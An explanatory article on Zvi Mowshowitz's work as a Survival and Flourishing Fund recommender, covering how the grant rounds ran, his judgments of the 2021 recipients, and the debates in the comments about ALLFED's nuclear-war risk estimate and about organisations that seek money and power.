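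Mowshowitz served on the Freedom Track and found that it cut its members off from everyone else. He could compare notes with only two other recommenders, which made it hard to divide the work. The instructions were also hard to apply. When he asked how much weight to give freedom, he was told to give it some, but not to the exclusion of other things. Few applications made a strong case based on freedom, so he favored the ones that did and otherwise looked for the best causes.

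He served on the same track again in 2025. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, recommenders in that round crossed the boundaries between tracks so often that the distinction meant less. Freedom Track recommenders directed $13.99 million, but only $1.11 million of the whole round went to applications aimed at freedom alone.

SFF protected the recommenders' time mainly through the speculation-grant filter. Mowshowitz explains that the panelists who make these early grants get money back for further grants, sometimes more than they spent, if the main recommenders value their choices. This rewards panelists for finding good applicants early, but also for guessing what the recommenders will like.

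Early speculation grants can also recreate the champion rule outside the main round, because an applicant keeps its grant even if the recommenders would have given it less. In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed $480,000 in speculation grants for a laboratory at the Australian National University, while the main process recommended $32,000.

Even after the filter, Mowshowitz still had well over 100 charities to evaluate in 2024, several times as many as in 2021, and no more time to do it. Half an hour on each of 100 applications would take 50 hours. He read most applications once, looked at selected documents and moved on if nothing suggested that the charity would meet his very high bar. He usually spent no more than an hour on the phone with even the applicants he investigated most closely. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was of limited help.

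Mowshowitz compared the work to blitz chess, in which players have only a few minutes for a whole game, and apologised to organisations whose projects might have persuaded him if he had been able to look further. The virtual recommender added to the work because it averaged everyone's scores, so he had to give sensible numbers even to charities he had no intention of funding himself.

For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) kept the three tracks and planned separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with specialist recommenders who would read only that round's applications. Main-round recommenders could also add an applicant that had no speculation grant, though SFF says this is rare and that more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. Because recommenders' time is limited, the rules still ask them only to skim every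 application that has received a speculation grant.

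## What did he say about the organisations, and how did they answer?

Mowshowitz judged the 2021 process partly by where the money went. The Survival and Flourishing Fund listed 19 payments to 17 recipients. The table combines payments from different donors to the same recipient.

| Recipient | Grant | Charity that received the money |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1,417,000 | Centre for Effective Altruism |
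| Center on Long-Term Risk | $1,218,000 | Effective Altruism Foundation |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) | $979,000 | Players Philanthropy Fund |
| Alpenglow Group | $885,000 | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $880,000 | Center for Applied Rationality |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $699,000 | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $591,000 | Centre for Effective Altruism |
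| Ought | $542,000 | Ought |
| New Science | $500,000 | New Science Research |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI collaboration | $498,000 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative |
| AI Objectives Institute | $485,000 | Foresight Institute |
| Topos Institute | $450,000 | Topos Institute |
| AI Safety Camp | $130,000 | Rethink Charity |
| Emergent Ventures India | $115,000 | The Mercatus Center |
| European Biostasis Foundation | $103,000 | European Biostasis Foundation |
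| Modeling Cooperation | $83,000 | Convergence Analysis |
| Research on AI & International Relations | $34,000 | Convergence Analysis |

Mowshowitz wrote that most of the money went to organisations with explicit EA branding in their application titles, and he counted Lightcone among them. SFF's list doesn't give those titles, but the names of the receiving charities are a reasonable substitute, since he refers to some applicants by both title and charity, as in "Alpenglow@CEA". The Centre for Effective Altruism and the Effective Altruism Foundation together received $4.81 million, or 50.1% of the total, so his claim only just holds without Lightcone. Including Lightcone, as he did, raises the share to 59%.

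Sometimes, though, the receiving charity was only a legal home for a project. The Centre for Effective Altruism received money for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, and for Alpenglow, which sought access to people in power. Only the EA Infrastructure Fund, which received 7% of the money, was named after the movement. The 50.1% is a better measure of who belonged to the network than of how much SFF spent on promoting effective altruism.

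### AI safety and science

Mowshowitz thought AI safety was by far the most important cause, but the applicants working on it made him despair. He expected the obviously good projects to have found money already, leaving a fund like SFF with a weaker selection. He also thought the central problem was so hard, with so few signs of progress along the way, that researchers drifted towards easier problems that didn't matter much.

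Topos excited him because its mathematicians were working on the hard problems they thought most important. They didn't share his and Tallinn's view of the dangers of AGI, and he would have chosen many details differently, but he wanted as many capable people as possible to try. He also thought the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, was clearly worth funding.

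He took longer to accept the Center on Long-Term Risk, which received the second-largest grant. It focuses on "s-risks", the possibility that the future will contain suffering on an enormous scale. Mowshowitz liked its detailed research plans, at least by the standards of the round, but he thought people's concern about s-risks was currently a bigger danger than s-risks themselves, a view he declined to argue for. He eventually accepted the group because it had a reasonable plan for limiting that danger.

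He found Ought harder to judge. It was using GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2020, to help researchers generate questions, classify data and extract information from papers. His first instinct was that this would do harm, because it would speed up the routine parts of research but not the thinking, and so would mostly help people who publish for the sake of publishing. Other recommenders were more positive, and it seemed to him that this was often because they knew the people involved.

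The researcher Jessica Taylor then helped him see that Ought was also testing an idea about how to build safe AI. The idea was that if a task can be broken into parts, and a machine can solve each part in a way that serves human goals, the whole task might be safe too. Part of him thought this might work, and part thought it was fundamentally confused. He ended up expecting more good than harm, which was enough for him to stop opposing the grant but not to fund it himself.

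He was harsher about several applicants whose papers all seemed to restate one model, an iterated prisoner's dilemma in which two AI developers repeatedly choose whether to take safety precautions. Each developer does better in any one round by skipping them, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both skip them than if neither does. The applicants then pointed out that such games can go badly and that somebody should do something, perhaps through regulation. Mowshowitz allowed that people might have to write the same official paper twenty times for twenty audiences before anyone listened, but he still didn't expect anything meaningful to come of it.

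He named none of these groups, because he had read their work under time pressure and didn't want other funders to copy a mistaken verdict. This protected the groups, but it left them with nothing specific to answer, and readers couldn't tell whether any of them had received money.

Outside AI, Mowshowitz looked for projects that would help people do real work instead of imitating whatever gets rewarded. He thought much of academic science had become such imitation, producing papers and grants but fewer and fewer discoveries. New Science aimed to change that, and he was optimistic enough about its staff to support it. He liked the European Biostasis Foundation because it was testing which techniques for preserving people at very low temperatures worked. He felt he should have been able to find something better, but the other applicants were weak. He had recruited one applicant himself, Emergent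 Ventures India, which makes small grants to talented people. He admired the economist Tyler Cowen's skill at choosing them.

Some of his rejections were close. He liked the idea behind SocialMinds, a project at Carnegie Mellon University, but wasn't convinced its team could carry it out. He feared he had made a mistake about another science project, PrivateARPA, because his notes hadn't saved and he may have relied too much on other people's impressions.

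The Charter Cities Institute promotes new cities with their own rules. Mowshowitz hoped such cities would allow things that rich countries forbid, such as challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The institute told him that this wasn't what it did. He stopped supporting it as a result, but praised its honesty.

### The one grant he thought harmful

Mowshowitz considered the AI Objectives Institute the only recipient that would do more harm than good, and its grant was the one he would have vetoed from the public list. He believed the institute wanted to bring AI "under democratic control" and then use it to enforce a political agenda. He objected to anyone doing this and also strongly opposed the agenda. Some other recommenders worried, more mildly, that people would come to associate AI safety with one side of politics.

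Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, asked in the comments why the grant was so bad. It didn't look like a great use of money to him, but it didn't look obviously harmful either. After Mowshowitz explained, Wei Dai noted that one of the institute's web pages did mention "democratic consultation", though the phrase hadn't stood out to him.

One of the institute's co-founders replied that the group was trying hard to avoid a political agenda and wanted advice from people with different views. Mowshowitz agreed to talk, but said that if so, its public communications were "highly misleading". The co-founder conceded that they had probably over-emphasised the idea that some bad market outcomes happen because something is missing from the "objective function", the quantity that markets maximise. The co-founder added that the institute had said too little about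 the opposite danger, that taxes, subsidies, regulations and product labels can backfire in much the same way as a badly specified AI, and that it wanted to reduce both kinds of failure.

Wei Dai didn't think the comparison made sense. He argued that a market consists of people trading for their own reasons, and has no place in its "source code" where someone can set a goal. It goes wrong when people's incentives keep them from an outcome that would be better for some and worse for nobody. He also asked how the institute's approach compared with the large economic literature on market and regulatory failure.

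A carbon tax fits both descriptions. It makes the market act as though a stable climate were one of its goals, although each trader still responds only to prices. The comparison with AI may therefore be a useful way to think about policy, but Wei Dai's question about economics is harder to answer, since economists already study such taxes without the comparison. As for Mowshowitz's charge, the co-founder's account makes a plan to impose one political programme seem less likely but doesn't rule it out. Mowshowitz still thought they disagreed about more than politics.

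### ALLFED and the chance of nuclear war

ALLFED looks for cheap ways to feed people after a disaster such as a nuclear war, when smoke could block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Mowshowitz rejected the applicants who were trying to prevent nuclear war, one of whom wanted to make a show called "Radioactive Road Tripping", because he saw no sign that their plans would reduce the risk. But ALLFED had noticed a huge problem that almost nobody was preparing for, and by his own rough calculation it was a very good investment.

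Other recommenders doubted that ALLFED could grow without losing quality, or thought that its founders should now leave the subject to professional academics. Mowshowitz dismissed the second objection because he thought the academics were working on solutions that were less efficient, more expensive and harder to put into practice in a crisis. He agreed that nobody had properly checked whether ALLFED's food technologies would work. But a "hindsight grant" was also considered, which would reward ALLFED for having started the field, whatever it did next.

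There were also doubts about ALLFED's honesty, which came to centre on its estimate of the annual chance of nuclear war, the disputed calculation that reduced its grant. Mowshowitz said ALLFED had averaged a range of estimates from a survey. He thought this might be acceptable for the first year. But each further year without a war is evidence that the lower estimates were right, and ALLFED hadn't adjusted for this even after someone pointed it out.

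Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who joined the discussion under Mowshowitz's post, gave a numerical example. Suppose the annual risk is equally likely to be 20% or 1%. The average is 10.5%, and if that were the true risk every year, the chance of at least one war in ten years would be

1 − (1 − 0.105)^10 ≈ 67%

The correct method works out the ten-year risk separately for each possibility and then averages:

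½ × (1 − 0.8^10) + ½ × (1 − 0.99^10) ≈ ½ × 89% + ½ × 10% ≈ 49%

Finnveden's comment gives 45% because of a misplaced bracket, but his argument still holds. A world with a 20% annual risk of war has an 11% chance of getting through ten years without one, while a world with a 1% risk has a 90% chance. Someone who has just lived through ten years without a war should therefore think the annual risk is probably 1%, and their estimate of the risk for the following year should fall from 10.5% to about 3%.

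David Denkenberger, who leads ALLFED, replied that the group had relied on a published fault tree analysis, which breaks the path to a disaster into steps and estimates the chance of each. This one covered inadvertent war, in which one side wrongly believes it is under attack and "retaliates". Officials had effectively never treated a false alarm as a probable missile attack, nor had leaders then decided to launch. For these two steps, the analysts had started by treating every probability as equally likely and then updated on the historical record.

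Under that method, a step that has never happened in n opportunities gets an estimated chance of 1/(n + 2). For example, if 98 false alarms had passed without a launch, the estimate would be 1%. Denkenberger argued that lowering the final answer again because there had been no nuclear war would count the same evidence twice.

Finnveden read the objection differently, as a point about future years without a nuclear war, which the estimate for later years should take into account. In the example with 98 false alarms, another 100 false alarms without a launch would halve the estimate to 0.5%, so a long forecast shouldn't use 1% throughout. But he thought this made little difference over the next few decades, because the world had already gone so long without a nuclear war. He guessed that the error in a forecast to 2100 might be between 2 and 10 percentage points.

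Denkenberger had other reasons to think the total wasn't too high. The fault tree left out deliberate attacks, accidental explosions that escalate, and wars involving China. He also said that reversing ALLFED's overall conclusion would take pessimistic values for the three to five most important inputs at once. Mowshowitz agreed that the error didn't change the case for funding the group.

Mowshowitz had imposed only a moderate penalty in the round. He saw the mistake as soon as someone showed him the calculation, but he guessed that most scientists wouldn't. He also blamed funders for demanding impressive numbers and then punishing the applicants who supplied them. Critics could treat a lower estimate from ALLFED as an admission that it had inflated its impact, and an unchanged one as a refusal to correct an error. He expected to find similar or worse problems in the analyses of GiveWell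 and Open Philanthropy, two of the best-known organisations in EA grantmaking.

After the post appeared, Mowshowitz and Denkenberger discussed the calculation by phone for several hours. Mowshowitz also wrote to the person who had first pointed out the error. In a postscript from March 2022, he said that ALLFED had made a satisfactory correction and that he had no concerns about its good faith. He now believed ALLFED had left the error in place because it hadn't understood what was wrong.

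Denkenberger explained that the revised model accounted for the years since the original data ended and lowered the annual risk further for future years. To avoid overstating its case, ALLFED left out other kinds of nuclear war that would have raised the risk again. It still estimated, after the revision, that work on emergency food was highly competitive with work on AGI safety. The critics were right about the mathematics, but the suspicion of dishonesty looks much weaker after this exchange, which came too late to affect the grant.

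### Money, influence and people like oneself

Mowshowitz thought donors should be "deeply skeptical" of any conclusion that the best way to do good is to "get people like me more money and/or access to power", and only somewhat less sceptical of plans to create more such people or build a community for them.

Alpenglow was the best case he saw for this kind of work, with solid evidence that it was getting meaningful access for people who would use it well. He still thought SFF had paid more than its fair share.

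Mowshowitz disliked regranting, or giving money to a fund that would then grant it to others, unless there was a very good reason. The Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund together received $2.1 million, 22% of the round. Their supporters argued that such funds could use cheaper labour to find small projects that SFF's recommenders had no time to evaluate. Mowshowitz worried about self-dealing and about several funds taking credit for the same good. He wrote that the whole thing might be "a giant circle of nothing" if EA funds mostly paid other EA funds to expand EA.

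He was less sure about the two funds themselves. The Long-Term Future Fund had some clear successes, including its support for the independent AI safety researcher John Wentworth, and most of its grants looked reasonable to him. He thought the EA Infrastructure Fund got far too much, although his own question in a meeting had clarified the matter for the recommender who then funded it generously. But he believed that funding individuals, when done well, was far better than funding organisations, and he admitted he might be wrong about the grant.

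He used his strongest language about two applicants who wanted to raise money from rich people. One planned to persuade company founders to pledge donations, and the other to approach heirs to fortunes. He called both "pyramid schemes". He expected such work to attract people who wanted to be the power behind the throne, and thought most of the money they raised would go to causes that didn't matter. SFF funded neither, but it bothered him that the recommenders seemed to have decided this by calculating the likely return. Most of them didn't share his unease.

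One commenter was more sympathetic to seeking money first. They said that many entrepreneurs plan to get rich and then do good, and that Elon Musk might not have found backers for SpaceX or Tesla without his earlier, less ambitious companies. Mowshowitz replied that building a useful company does good directly, and called Amazon the best charity in the world. He was also optimistic about Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who had made his money quickly and "by being right". FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, which fits Mowshowitz's warnings about what pursuing money does to people much better than his optimism.

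Another commenter, Mauricio, became more sympathetic to the argument against seeking power after trying to reconstruct it, but he remained sceptical. He could see why someone would object if extra power did little to help solve important problems, but in that case he would have expected Mowshowitz to write about the small benefits instead of the downsides.

Mowshowitz called this reconstruction a good first attempt, but he thought Mauricio was treating the dangers as practical problems that careful people could avoid, serious only for those who went "all-in" on power. Mowshowitz believed that nobody could avoid them entirely, and that they could reverse a group's values long before it went all-in. People who seek power pick up new habits and friends, and then have to spend their efforts protecting what they have gained. New power also tends to go to the members who want it most. He still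 thought money and power were highly valuable, so he asked for deep scepticism rather than a ban.

If Mauricio is right that safeguards can work, a donor can fund an influential group and watch for warning signs, but Mowshowitz's view implies that the people watching may change along with the group. Mowshowitz described how this could happen but gave Mauricio no example of an EA organisation where it had. His argument therefore supports caution more than it supports his confidence that the problem is unavoidable.

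Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked how Lightcone fitted into this. Mowshowitz had praised its plan to give people doing important work an office, free food and help with everyday chores, so that they would lose less time to small inconveniences. Shah thought this looked like a central example of building and funding "a community of people like me". He asked whether Mowshowitz had enough evidence to overcome his usual scepticism or thought Lightcone belonged in a different category. Shah guessed it was the evidence, and that Mowshowitz believed Lightcone's staff were unusually good at getting real things done.

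Mowshowitz had already conceded much of this in the post, writing that Lightcone's plan would improve life for a group of people he at least partly belonged to, and that he probably shouldn't be the one deciding whether to fund it. He knew the people there well, and one was a close friend. After some doubt, he agreed that stepping aside had been right. Another reader compared the plan to the old system of lifelong posts at Oxford and Cambridge, where some academics used their freedom to write books and others did little. The reader didn't mean the comparison as a criticism and thought some waste was inevitable.

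### His later charity lists

Mowshowitz later published lists of charities for other donors to consider, but they are a poor guide to whether he changed his mind about the groups he had criticised, because a charity could be missing for several reasons. He announced before the first list that it would be purely positive and would leave out any charity that didn't want to appear or about which he had nothing helpful enough to say. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) set a higher bar because the list had grown so long, and included some groups that had applied to neither of the two latest rounds.

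In *The Big Nonprofits Post*, Mowshowitz (2024) recalled seeing few great opportunities in 2021, so he might not have funded some of the groups he supported that year if they had applied alongside the stronger applicants of 2024. He also put less weight than before on theoretical AI safety research that would take a long time to produce results, although he still thought more money for it could do a great deal of good.

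His views on spending were much the same. Other recommenders in 2024 worried that charities' salaries and expenses were too high. Mowshowitz worried more that they were too low, especially in AI, where the same people could earn far more at companies. He also worried that good staff lost productive time to watching every expense. He had supported Lightcone's offices and free meals for a similar reason.
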